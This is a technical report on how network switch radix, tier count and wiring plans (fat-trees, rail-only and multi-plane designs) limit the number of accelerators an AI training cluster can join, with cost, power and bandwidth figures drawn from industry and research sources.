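# Network limits on AI cluster size, and training across several data centers

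## The networks inside and between AI data centers

An AI training cluster is a large set of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI training, connected by a network so they can work on one model at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known alternative. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs in one data center building and its successor, Llama 4, on more than 100,000 in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026).

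At that size the network is a large part of the machine. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the network accounts for roughly 20 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. The network also limits how many accelerators one training run can use. It has become relevant to governments because some laws and treaty proposals define a cluster by how its machines connect.

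### Why one accelerator is not enough

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Memory is one obstacle to training a model on a single chip. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes (GB), and the working data of training often brings the total to between four and ten times that, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). An NVIDIA H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 GB of memory.

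Finishing training in a reasonable time takes more GPUs than fitting the model in memory. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. About 102 H100s have enough memory for the parameters and the records that training keeps about each of them. Finishing the training in 60 days takes about 18,500, assuming every GPU runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

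Because 102 and 18,500 are so far apart, developers divide the accelerators in a large run into many groups. They spread one copy of the model over each group and give each group a different share of the training text. For Llama 3.1, each group had 128 GPUs, and 145 groups of that size would contain 18,560.

### What the accelerators exchange in one step

Each training step uses a batch of text, typically one to ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order as arrays of numbers called activations, and the last layer predicts each next token. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that measures how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The copies of the model then add up their gradients, and each applies the same update to its parameters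 before the next step begins.

When a model trains on a single chip, its activations and gradients stay in local memory. If a copy of the model is split across many accelerators, they have to exchange activations during the forward and backward passes, and if there are many copies, those have to exchange gradients too. In synchronous training, every step sums the updates from all accelerators, so one late message or slow machine delays all the others.

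The summing operation, called all-reduce, adds up numbers held by many accelerators and returns the total to all of them. In the simplest version, each of *n* accelerators sends its whole array, of size *M*, to all the others, so each one sends (*n* − 1) × *M*. A ring all-reduce cuts the array into *n* pieces and passes them around a circle, first to add them up and then to hand out the sums. Each accelerator then sends 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *M*, which is less than twice the array's size however many accelerators take part. With eight accelerators and an array of 256 megabytes (MB), each accelerator sends 448 MB in the ring version, compared with about 1.8 GB in the simplest version.

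The ring's drawback is that *n* accelerators need 2 × (*n* − 1) rounds in sequence, and each round adds some delay. An all-reduce that follows the branches of a tree needs about 2 × log₂ *n* rounds, so 1,024 accelerators need 20 rounds instead of 2,046. Trees work better for small arrays, where these delays take up most of the time, while rings work better for large arrays, where most of the time is spent sending data.

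Avesani and colleagues measured how communication slows training on a deliberately modest system. They trained a small model, GPT-2, on seven servers with one GPU each, connected by links of 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A step took 930 milliseconds on one GPU and 1,390 on seven, including 340 for the all-reduce. The seven GPUs processed 4.7 times as much text as one in the same time. Current clusters have links 40 to 80 times faster and much faster chips, so these proportions do not carry over to them.

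### Four ways to divide the work

Developers combine several methods of dividing the work, and these put very different loads on the network. The list below runs from the most demanding to the least.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among several accelerators. They must combine their partial results before any of them can continue, which usually takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. For a model of GPT-2's size on eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues report one 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. For Llama 3.1 405B, Xu and colleagues estimate that each accelerator needs 235 to 470 GB/s to finish each all-reduce in one to two milliseconds.

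Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks ("experts") and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The experts are on different accelerators, so tokens travel to their experts and back in every such layer, in both the forward and backward passes. In the GPT-2-sized example, this traffic comes to 175 MB per accelerator per layer. It is also uneven, because some experts receive more tokens than others.

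In pipeline parallelism, each group of accelerators holds several consecutive layers and sends its activations to the next group. In the backward pass, gradients return along the same path. To keep all groups busy, developers split each batch of text into small portions, so that one group can work on the second portion while the next group works on the first. Only neighboring groups communicate, and they do so far less often. In the same example, they send 50 MB in each direction per portion, during forward and backward passes that last 240 and 480 milliseconds. If the data arrives late, the receiving group sits idle.

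Data parallelism trains many copies of the model, each on its own share of the text. The copies exchange gradients once per update. Each exchange is as large as the model, which means 256 MB for the small example and 810 GB for a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per gradient. The larger exchange is still about 6.3 GB per GPU when spread over the 128 GPUs of one copy. During the backward pass, the copies can start summing one layer's gradients as soon as they are ready, while the accelerators compute those of the layer before it.

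The ranking depends more on how much of the traffic can overlap with computation in this way than on raw volume. Xu and colleagues' bandwidth figures would put pipeline parallelism (134 to 268 GB/s) slightly above expert parallelism (117 to 235 GB/s), although the two ranges come from different models with different time allowances. Meta's engineers rank the types of parallelism by how much computation has to wait for communication. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in their experience, computation often stops for the whole of a tensor-parallel exchange and for part of an expert-parallel or pipeline-parallel exchange, while data-parallel traffic mostly overlaps with other work.

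### Switches, ports and tiers

A network of this kind consists of cables and switches. A switch takes in data at one port (the socket for one cable) and forwards it through another toward its destination. Its radix is the number of ports it has at a given port speed. The radix depends on the speed because a switch has a fixed total capacity, which its makers can divide into fewer fast ports or more slow ones.

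When there are more machines than one switch has ports, engineers arrange switches in tiers. The lowest tier connects to the servers, the second connects the switches of the lowest, and so on. Data bound for a distant machine goes up through the tiers and back down, and each switch adds a small delay. In Meta's buildings, the first tier connects the GPUs in a rack, the second connects racks into what Meta calls an AI zone, and the third connects the zones in a building.

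Engineers often save money by giving a network's upper tiers less capacity than the lower tiers could fill. The ratio between the two is called oversubscription. If three times as much bandwidth enters a layer as leaves it, the ratio is 1:3. Meta used a ratio of 1:7 between AI zones in its Llama 3 network and 1:2.8 in the later network that Si and colleagues describe. If all the GPUs in a zone sent data to other zones at once, a GPU with a 400 Gb/s link would get about 57 Gb/s in the first network and 143 Gb/s in the second.

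A related measure, bisection bandwidth, describes the network as a whole. It is the total capacity of the cables between two equal halves of the machines, with the halves chosen to make that capacity as small as possible. Large all-reduces among copies of a model depend on it because their data has to get from one half to the other. Adding servers doesn't increase it unless the upper tiers of the network grow as well.

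A server's processor ordinarily sends data by copying it through the operating system, which becomes a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids this by letting one machine's network adapter read from or write to another machine's memory, including GPU memory, with little work for either processor. Two families of equipment offer RDMA. InfiniBand is a dedicated system with RDMA built in, while Ethernet, the general standard for data center networks, carries it using an added protocol called RoCE, which Meta uses.

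### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

The accelerators in one server or rack share a scale-up network, which has very fast links over very short distances. According to APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023), each GPU in a server with eight H100s can send 3,600 Gb/s to the others in the server and 400 Gb/s outside it. NVIDIA has since extended the scale-up network from the server to the rack, and Bonato and colleagues ran some of their workloads on racks in which 72 GPUs share one. Xu and colleagues define a scale-up network as one that sustains the bandwidth and short delays that a workload's most tightly coupled accelerators need, rather than by a fixed number. They note that the industry has not yet settled its vocabulary.

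The scale-out network connects servers and racks within a data center through tiers of switches. Current adapters for it reach 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, per port. The scale-across network, the newest of the three, connects buildings, campuses or regions so that one job can use the accelerators in all of them.

| Network | What it joins | Distance | Bandwidth | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
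| Scale-up | Accelerators in a server or rack | Within the rack | Over 600 GB/s | A few hundred nanoseconds | Bonato and colleagues |
| Scale-out | Servers and racks | Within the data center | 25–200 GB/s per link | Microseconds | Bonato and colleagues |
| Scale-out, between zones | Meta's AI zones | About 5 km | Oversubscription of 1:2 to 1:4 | 20–30 microseconds | Li and colleagues |
| Scale-across | Buildings | Tens to hundreds of km | Oversubscription of 1:3 and beyond | 50 microseconds or more | Li and colleagues |

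Over longer distances, most of the delay is the time light takes to travel. Light takes five microseconds to cover a kilometer of glass fiber, so 5 km adds 25 microseconds and 10 km adds 50, which nearly matches Meta's figures. Better switches cannot shorten this time. Inside a building, switches account for a larger share of the delay. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, Si and colleagues report a delay 7 times as long between racks in one zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. They attribute the increase to both switching and cable length.

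Sources draw the line between scale-out and scale-across at different distances. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories*, which describes the company's own product, applies "scale-across" to anything over 500 meters, including links between buildings on one campus. Meta's table lists scale-out links at 5 km. Bonato and colleagues put the latency of links between data centers above 500 microseconds, which would mean roughly 100 km of fiber. Two buildings a kilometer apart may therefore count as one data center or two, depending on the definition, and the same uncertainty affects any rule that depends on machines being in one place.

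Developers divide the work to suit these networks. Tensor parallelism usually stays within the scale-up network. In its 100,000-GPU runs, Meta kept tensor and expert parallelism inside a zone, ran pipeline parallelism between zones, and used only data parallelism between buildings, where capacity is scarcest and delays are longest.

Engineers call a single network of switches and links a fabric. The rest of this report covers what limits the number of accelerators that one fabric can usefully join, and what using several fabrics for one run means for the training itself and for government rules about clusters.

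## How switch ports and network tiers limit the number of accelerators

A switch with 128 ports can connect at most 128 accelerators. In a larger network, some ports have to link to other switches, which leaves fewer for accelerators. The maximum number of accelerators in a scale-out network therefore depends on the number of ports per switch, called the radix, and the number of switch tiers.

The calculation assumes that each accelerator has one network port and that the network is non-blocking, meaning that all the accelerators can send at full speed at once without overloading the upper tiers. Engineers call this kind of layered network a fat-tree because its total bandwidth does not decrease toward the top. According to AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025), a guide for buyers of the company's GPUs, AI engineers also use the term for a layout in which all of a server's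 network adapters connect to the same switch.

### Deriving the limit

In a two-tier network of switches with radix *R*, each lower switch needs as much bandwidth to the upper switches as to its accelerators. Engineers therefore connect half of its ports, *R*/2, to accelerators and the other half to upper switches. The upper switches have nothing above them, so they can use all *R* ports for links to lower switches. Each upper switch needs a link to every lower switch, so there can be at most *R* lower switches. With *R*/2 accelerators on each, the network connects at most *R* × *R*/2 = *R*²/2 accelerators.

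For a 128-port switch, this gives 128 lower switches with 64 accelerators each, or 8,192 accelerators in total. Each lower switch also has 64 uplinks, one to each of 64 upper switches. A Cisco (2026) reference design uses the same numbers, and Cisco lists 8,192 as the most GPUs that two tiers of its 128-port switch can connect at 400 Gb/s. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,000 GPUs, nearly twice as many.

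In a three-tier network, the middle switches also have half their ports facing down and half facing up. Engineers group *R*/2 lower switches and *R*/2 middle switches into a pod, in which every lower switch connects to every middle switch. A pod serves (*R*/2)² accelerators and has the same number of links up to the top tier. Each top switch has one link to each pod, so the network can have *R* pods and *R* × (*R*/2)² = *R*³/4 accelerators. With 128 ports per switch, a pod serves 4,096 accelerators and the whole network serves 524,288.

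Each additional tier multiplies the limit by *R*/2. For *L* tiers, the limit is 2(*R*/2)^*L*. The factor of 2 is there because the top switches use all their ports for downward links, while switches in lower tiers use only half.

In *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008) worked out the three-tier version for data centers, adapting a design that Charles Clos had devised for telephone switches more than fifty years earlier. Data centers then relied on a few large, expensive switches at the top of the network, and they proposed replacing these with many small, identical ones. With 48-port switches, their design would connect 27,648 machines for $8.64 million, compared with about $37 million for conventional methods.

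A group of switches can be thought of as one larger switch. In an example from Lockwood's public notes on supercomputer networks, 48 switches with 64 ports each, arranged with 16 above the other 32, behave like a single switch with 1,024 ports. Using groups like this in place of single switches at the top of a network adds a tier.

Real networks often stay somewhat below the limit. AMD recommends giving the upper tier 16 percent more capacity than the accelerators can fill, as a margin. On a 128-port switch, that would leave about 59 ports for accelerators instead of 64, and the two-tier limit would fall from 8,192 accelerators to about 7,550. Engineers can also exceed the limit by accepting oversubscription.

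A network with the right number of cables may still not reach full speed. A non-blocking plan ensures only that some set of paths exists over which all the machines could send at their full rate. The network of 48-port switches that Al-Fares and colleagues describe has 576 equally short paths between any two machines in different pods. If the routing software sends all the traffic between two pods over one of those paths, that path becomes congested while the others are idle. Al-Fares and colleagues therefore had to change how the switches choose paths as well as how the cables run.

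### Counting switches and links

The same reasoning gives the number of switches. To join *N* accelerators at full bandwidth, every tier needs *N* ports facing down. Each switch below the top tier has *R*/2 such ports, so each of those tiers needs 2*N*/*R* switches. Top-tier switches have *R* each, so that tier needs only *N*/*R*. A network with *L* tiers therefore needs (2*L* − 1) × *N*/*R* switches, or (2*L* − 1)(*R*/2)^(*L* − 1) at its maximum size.

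A network with *L* tiers has *N* links between the accelerators and the lowest tier and another *N* between each tier and the next, so it has *L* links per accelerator. A message that has to cross the top tier passes through 2*L* − 1 switches, which is three in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one.

| Ports per switch | Most accelerators, two tiers | Switches for that number | Most accelerators, three tiers | Switches for that number |
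|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 | 5,120 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 192 | 524,288 | 20,480 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 216 | 746,496 | 25,920 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 768 | 33,554,432 | 327,680 |

Doubling the number of ports on each switch (its radix) quadruples the two-tier limit and multiplies the three-tier limit by eight. It also halves the number of switches per accelerator, so switch makers compete on radix as well as speed. Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, ranks radix as equally important as bandwidth and delay for current AI systems.

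### Fewer fast ports or more slow ones

A switch chip's radix, or number of ports, depends partly on how its lanes are grouped. Lanes are the fixed-speed electrical channels through which data enters and leaves the chip. Tomahawk 6, a chip from the American company Broadcom, has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, for a total of 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s). Eight lanes make one 1.6 Tb/s port, according to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, which gives the chip 64 ports. With four lanes per port it has 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, with two it has 256 of 400 Gb/s, and with one it has 512 of 200 Gb/s. The distributor Mouser's product page, *Broadcom BCM78910 102.4Tb/s Tomahawk® 6 Ethernet Switches*, lists all four configurations.

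The choice has a large effect on the limit. Two tiers of this chip connect 2,048 accelerators at 1.6 Tb/s, 8,192 at 800 Gb/s, 32,768 at 400 Gb/s and 131,072 at 200 Gb/s. Broadcom advertises the 200 Gb/s configuration in a feature list, reproduced in insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025), which lists more than 100,000 accelerators in two tiers "at 200 Gbps/link". A later announcement, in Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026), gives a figure of up to 128K, which is 131,072 if K stands for 1,024.

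In that configuration, each accelerator has 200 Gb/s of bandwidth, a quarter of what current 800 Gb/s adapters can deliver and half of what an H100 has outside its server. For the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section, a ring all-reduce of each GPU's 6.3 GB of gradients takes about 0.13 seconds at 800 Gb/s and about half a second at 200 Gb/s. Overlapping communication with computation may hide part of the difference, but the number of accelerators that two tiers can join still means little without the port speed.

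However, dividing a chip into slow ports doesn't waste any of its capacity. The 131,072-accelerator network uses 768 switches, four times as many as the 192 in the 8,192-accelerator network, and carries four times as much total traffic, so both use the same number of switches per unit of bandwidth. An accelerator can therefore get its full speed back by connecting to several slow networks in parallel, known as planes.

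### The switches available in late 2026

Tomahawk 6 went from first samples to volume production in less than three quarters, Converge Digest reported in March 2026. Broadcom (2026) was still featuring it as its scale-out chip at an industry summit in October. In February, Cisco announced a direct competitor with the same 102.4 Tb/s capacity, the Silicon One G300, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*. The first systems built on the G300 were shipping to customers by October, according to Cisco (2026). Marvell's Teralynx T100 also has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, but Morgan wrote in July that Marvell was only about to send out samples.

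NVIDIA's complete switches include the InfiniBand Q3450, which has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, and the Ethernet SN6810, which has 128, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. NVIDIA's product page for the Q3450 states that the switch can connect over 10,000 GPUs in a non-blocking two-level fat-tree, which agrees with the formula's 10,368. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, already runs production work on a Q3450 cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec, according to Rojas (2026) in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*. NVIDIA has begun shipping the Ethernet line to selected partners, according to TrendForce analysts cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

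| Switch or chip | Total capacity | Ports | Two-tier limit at 800 Gb/s | Source for ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s or 512 × 200 Gb/s | 8,192 | Mouser |
| NVIDIA Spectrum SN6810 | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 8,192 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Quantum-X Q3450 | 115 Tb/s | 144 × 800 Gb/s | 10,368 | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's SN6800 combines four 102.4 Tb/s chips in one box, for a total of 409.6 Tb/s across 512 ports of 800 Gb/s. If the outside ports use the full capacity of all four chips, none is left for passing data between chips. The box would then work as four separate switches, and it could serve 512 ports at that speed only if each port divided its lanes among the four chips. Dividing the lanes this way builds parallel planes but doesn't raise the radix of the chip itself.

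With any of these switches from the leading makers, a buyer who wants 800 Gb/s per accelerator and a non-blocking network with only two tiers can connect between 8,000 and about 10,400 accelerators. The next increase will probably come from faster lanes. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Cisco announced plans for optical modules that run at 400 Gb/s per lane, and said one purpose was to avoid extra tiers. A chip with 512 such lanes would have 256 ports of 800 Gb/s, which would raise the two-tier limit to 32,768 accelerators.

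### What a third tier costs

An operator who needs more accelerators than two tiers allow can add a third tier. Cisco's reference design lists the parts for two-tier and three-tier networks built with the same switch, which has 128 ports at 400 Gb/s.

| | 8,192 GPUs, two tiers | 16,384 GPUs, three tiers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower switches | 128 | 256 | 2× |
| Middle switches (upper switches in the two-tier network) | 64 | 256 | 4× |
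| Top switches | None | 128 | – |
| All switches | 192 | 640 | 3.3× |
| Optical transceivers | 20,480 | 57,344 | 2.8× |
| Cables | 16,384 | 49,152 | 3× |

At the limit, doubling the number of GPUs more than triples the number of switches. As the formulas predict, switches per GPU increase by two-thirds, from 3/*R* to 5/*R*, and cables per GPU increase by half, from two to three. These per-GPU increases happen only once, so when the cluster doubles again to 32,768 GPUs, the number of switches only doubles, to 1,280.

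Adding a third tier to a running cluster is hard. In a two-tier network, the upper switches use all their ports for links downward. With a tier above them, half of those ports have to connect upward, so the middle tier needs twice as many switches for the same GPUs, and technicians have to move cables. Cisco strongly recommends installing the switches for the planned maximum size from the start, because re-cabling takes a long time and the cluster has to stop during the work. An operator who may later want 16,000 GPUs should therefore decide on the maximum size before installing the first 8,000.

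Much of the added expense is in transceivers, the modules at the ends of an optical cable that convert electrical signals to light and back. Servers once sat close enough to their first switch to use cheap copper cables. NVIDIA explains that in AI data centers, that switch has moved to the end of the row, and even the link from the accelerator to the lowest tier is now usually optical. In a 2025 speech reported by Fierce Network, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that each GPU needs about six transceivers, at $1,000 each. A three-tier network requires six because it has three links per GPU, with a transceiver at each end. By that rough figure, the third tier adds $2,000 per GPU, or about $33 million for 16,384 GPUs, before the cost of any switches. Cisco's design uses fewer modules because each one on the switch side serves two links.

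All About Circuits, drawing on an interview with Broadcom, reports that a three-tier network needs 67 percent more optics than a two-tier network of equal reach and uses roughly twice the power. The optics figure is right if one counts only the transceivers in the switches, which rise from three to five per GPU. The increase is 50 percent if one also counts the accelerators' own transceivers. The number of switches also rises by 67 percent, so power would double only if the switches in the two networks also differed. Broadcom is comparing its own chip with those of its competitors, and the power figure deserves more caution than the optics figure.

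### Reducing the power per link

Switch makers are now trying to reduce the power each link uses. In a conventional switch, the transceivers plug into the front panel, several inches from the chip. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the electrical signal can lose up to 22 decibels over that distance, according to NVIDIA, leaving less than one percent of its power. The transceiver needs extra circuits to recover the data, and a single interface often draws 30 watts. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light right next to the chip. This cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so roughly 40 percent of the power arrives, and an interface can draw as little as 9 watts.

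The saving for a whole switch is smaller, since the chip needs power too. A standard switch draws about 7.0 kilowatts (kW) and the co-packaged one 3.95 kW, according to Lambda's figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*. The 3.05 kW difference is almost exactly 144 ports times the 21 watts that NVIDIA says each one can save. Lambda may have started from NVIDIA's numbers, so the agreement does not independently confirm them.

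A third tier also increases the switch power needed per GPU. Lambda counts 216 switches for 10,368 GPUs and 1,440 for 41,472, which match the formulas for two and three tiers of 144-port switches. With standard switches, that is 146 watts per GPU in two tiers and 243 in three. The difference of 97 watts is about 7 percent of the 1.4 kW per GPU that Lambda assumes when it converts saved power into additional GPUs. With co-packaged optics, the two figures are 82 and 137 watts, so three tiers of these switches would draw slightly less power per GPU than two tiers of standard ones.

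More links also mean more parts that can break, and one broken link can stall a large training run. NVIDIA claims that co-packaged switches are ten times as resilient because they contain fewer optical components, and Rojas quotes a newer claim of up to 15 times. Lambda's own tests support a more modest conclusion. Throughput was the same as with pluggable modules, delays were 4 to 10 percent shorter, and the optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. Cooler parts may well last longer, but only several years of failure records from large clusters could establish a tenfold gain in resilience. Supply is also uncertain, as TrendForce expects manufacturing yields and packaging capacity to limit the market's growth.

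For a given radix, port speed and number of tiers, a non-blocking network has a fixed maximum size, which cheaper links do not raise. With 144-port switches, two tiers can connect at most 10,368 accelerators, while three can connect 746,496, or 72 times as many. On the figures above, the third tier requires two-thirds more switch capacity, one more optical link and between 55 and 97 more watts per accelerator, and the longest messages pass through two more switches. The added cost is substantial but not prohibitive for a company that is already buying tens of thousands of GPUs.

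## Wiring plans that raise the limit

The fat-tree formula assumes that any accelerator may need to send data to any other at full speed. Training traffic follows a much more regular pattern, so engineers can connect more accelerators with the same switches. Some plans leave out links that training rarely uses, while others split each accelerator's connection among several parallel networks. Unless noted otherwise, the examples below use switches with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, which can join at most 8,192 accelerators in a two-tier fat-tree.

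### Rail-optimized networks

Each GPU in an eight-GPU server usually has its own network adapter. The simplest layout connects all eight adapters to the same switch. A rail-optimized network connects them to eight different switches, so that the first GPUs of many servers share one set of switches, the second GPUs share another, and so on. Each set is a rail. Switches in the upper tier join the rails, so every GPU can still reach every other.

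A rail-optimized network does not raise the maximum. Each lower switch still has 64 ports for GPUs, and a two-tier network still connects at most 8,192 GPUs. The layout changes which GPUs are only one switch apart. Each lower switch serves one GPU in each of 64 servers, instead of all the GPUs in eight servers as in the simple layout.

The second arrangement fits the way developers divide a model. Tensor parallelism stays inside the server, and most of the remaining traffic runs between GPUs in the same position. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023), a study from MIT and Meta, calculated the traffic for GPT-style models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 GPUs. Tensor parallelism accounted for over 75 percent of the data, and over 99 percent of GPU pairs exchanged none. In the largest model, about 300 GB moved between GPUs in the same server and about 6 GB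 between servers. None of the traffic between servers left its rail.

AMD's *Reference Network Design Architecture* (2025) compares rails with the simple layout, which it calls a tree. Rails suit ring all-reduces and large jobs but cost more to build. Trees are better at carrying traffic between GPUs in different positions, and a failure affects less of the cluster. If a lower switch fails in a tree, eight servers lose their connections, whereas the same failure in a rail network causes 64 servers to lose one GPU's connection each.

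### Rail-only networks

If training sends almost nothing between rails, the switches that join the rails carry little traffic. Wang and colleagues propose removing them and using the freed ports for more GPUs. Each rail then becomes a separate network, and the fat-tree limit applies to each rail instead of the whole cluster. With eight rails, two tiers of 128-port switches can connect 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 GPUs.

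A GPU can still send data to a different rail by passing it over the server's scale-up network to the GPU on that rail, which forwards it to its destination. This detour adds the most time to all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends something to every other, as in expert parallelism. Wang and colleagues show that it lengthens these exchanges by roughly the ratio of scale-out to scale-up bandwidth. For an H100, that is 400 divided by 3,600 Gb/s, or about 11 percent, and for the older A100 it is about 8 percent. All-to-all exchanges made up 27 percent of the traffic in the small mixture-of-experts model they analyzed, so the whole training step would slow by a smaller percentage.

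In return, they estimate that a rail-only network costs 38 to 77 percent less than a conventional one and uses 37 to 75 percent less power. The 77 percent saving is for 32,768 GPUs on 128-port switches, where the conventional design needs 1,280 switches in three tiers and the rail-only design needs 256 in a single tier. This saving depends on very large scale-up networks, because a single tier can connect at most 128 GPUs per rail. The cluster therefore needs 256 rails, which requires 256 GPUs in each scale-up network. With eight-GPU servers, each rail would have 4,096 GPUs and need two tiers. The rail-only design would then need 768 switches in total, and at the study's prices the saving would fall to 38 percent.

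The price of optics matters much less. The study assumes $199 per transceiver, one-fifth of the $1,000 price that NVIDIA's Huang gave in 2025. At $1,000, the savings in the two cases would still be 72 and 36 percent.

The claim that training runs just as fast comes from a mathematical model of a training step. Its estimates of GPU utilization differed from published results by 1.8 percent for a trillion-parameter model and 10.8 percent for a 22-billion-parameter model.

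### DeepSeek's test of separate rails

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has since tested the idea on a real cluster, building a rail-only network that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls a multi-plane fat-tree. Each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to its own two-tier network, and traffic between the eight networks has to pass through a server. With 64-port switches at 400 Gb/s, each network can connect 2,048 GPUs, for a total of 16,384. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 GPUs, citing policy and regulatory constraints.

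*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compared this network with a rail-optimized one on the same cluster. DeepSeek's engineers trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,048 GPUs with each network.

| | Separate rails | Joined rails |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 272.80 billion | 272.52 billion |
| Time per step | 19.926 seconds | 19.946 seconds |
| Share of peak GPU speed used | 43.73% | 43.68% |

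The differences are within measurement error. This is good evidence that V3 training did not need the links between rails, even though expert parallelism produces a lot of all-to-all traffic. Forwarding data through servers may still add overhead, which the test could not measure because NVIDIA's communication software forwarded data that way in both networks. DeepSeek had also designed the model to limit traffic between servers by sending each token to experts in at most four of them. Communication still occupied up to 20 of each GPU's processing blocks during training. A single two-tier network of 64-port switches could have held all 2,048 GPUs, so the test is weak evidence about performance at 16,384.

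The paper's cost estimates, which use a method from earlier research on network design, are $4,390 per GPU for the 16,384-GPU network and $7,500 per GPU for a three-tier fat-tree with 65,536 GPUs. The smaller network therefore costs 41 percent less per GPU, close to the 38 percent saving for eight-GPU servers calculated from Wang and colleagues' prices.

### Multi-plane networks

DeepSeek's engineers would have preferred to link every GPU to every plane, but their InfiniBand adapters could not support it. In that design, each adapter splits its bandwidth among several ports, each leading to a separate plane. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) treats both this design and the rail-only network as multi-plane fat-trees. A GPU in a rail-only network sends all its scale-out traffic into one plane, while a GPU with a multi-port adapter can use all of them.

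An adapter can divide an accelerator's 800 Gb/s connection into four 200 Gb/s links, one to each of four planes. A 102.4 Tb/s switch has 512 ports at 200 Gb/s, compared with 128 at 800 Gb/s, so each plane can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 accelerators in two tiers.

All four planes connect the same 131,072 accelerators, so together they give each one its full 800 Gb/s. A two-tier network with 800 Gb/s ports can connect only one-sixteenth as many accelerators. Each plane needs 768 switches, for a total of 3,072, and data passes through at most three of them. A three-tier network of the same size with 800 Gb/s ports would need 5,120 switches, and data would pass through up to five.

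Engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA have put this design into production. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), Araujo, Chow and colleagues consider how to connect 100,000 GPUs at 800 Gb/s with 51.2 Tb/s switches, which have only 64 ports at that speed. Three tiers of these switches can connect 65,536 GPUs. Splitting each connection into eight 100 Gb/s links gives each switch 512 ports, so two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs. The researchers calculate that, at full bandwidth, the two-tier network needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network.

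The companies run some clusters with four planes of 200 Gb/s and others with eight planes of 100 Gb/s. On an eight-plane cluster, Araujo and colleagues measured up to 92 GB/s per adapter, out of a nominal 100 GB/s, with 42,000 GPUs exchanging data at once. Each server in that test exchanged data with only one neighbor, which is less demanding for a network than an all-to-all exchange. The largest training job they describe used 75,000 GPUs, at least half the design's limit.

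Multi-plane networks need traffic to be spread unusually evenly across their planes. In ordinary RDMA, a stream of data follows a single path, which would leave three planes idle in a four-plane network. The adapter therefore has to spread each stream's packets over all planes, and the receiving adapter has to accept them in any order. In the system that Araujo and colleagues built, each packet carries the memory address for its contents, so the receiver can store them immediately. The sender typically rotates among 128 to 256 paths, with an equal number in each plane.

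An equal split works well as long as the planes are equally fast. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, argue that if one plane slows down, an adapter that keeps splitting traffic equally will slow the whole transfer to match. NVIDIA's adapters track congestion in each plane separately and shift packets away from the slow one. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that they have not seen it in production. The two groups overlap, since NVIDIA engineers worked on both systems.

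The cabling is more complicated too, because each adapter has four links, each to a different switch. NVIDIA uses passive boxes that sort the optical fibers by plane. Khashab and colleagues report that customers have deployed Spectrum-X in tens of clusters with more than a million GPUs in total. That total covers all Spectrum-X deployments, not just multi-plane networks, and the product dates back to the H100 generation. Their evaluation used testbeds of about 1,000 GPUs and simulations of up to 256,000 endpoints.

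### Alibaba's two planes

Alibaba Cloud had a two-plane network in production well before these systems. Its High-Performance Network (HPN) is also rail-optimized and connects each GPU's adapter to two lower switches, one in each plane. According to @Scale's conference abstract *Alibaba HPN*, it connects about 15,000 GPUs in two tiers, while a network of that size usually needs three.

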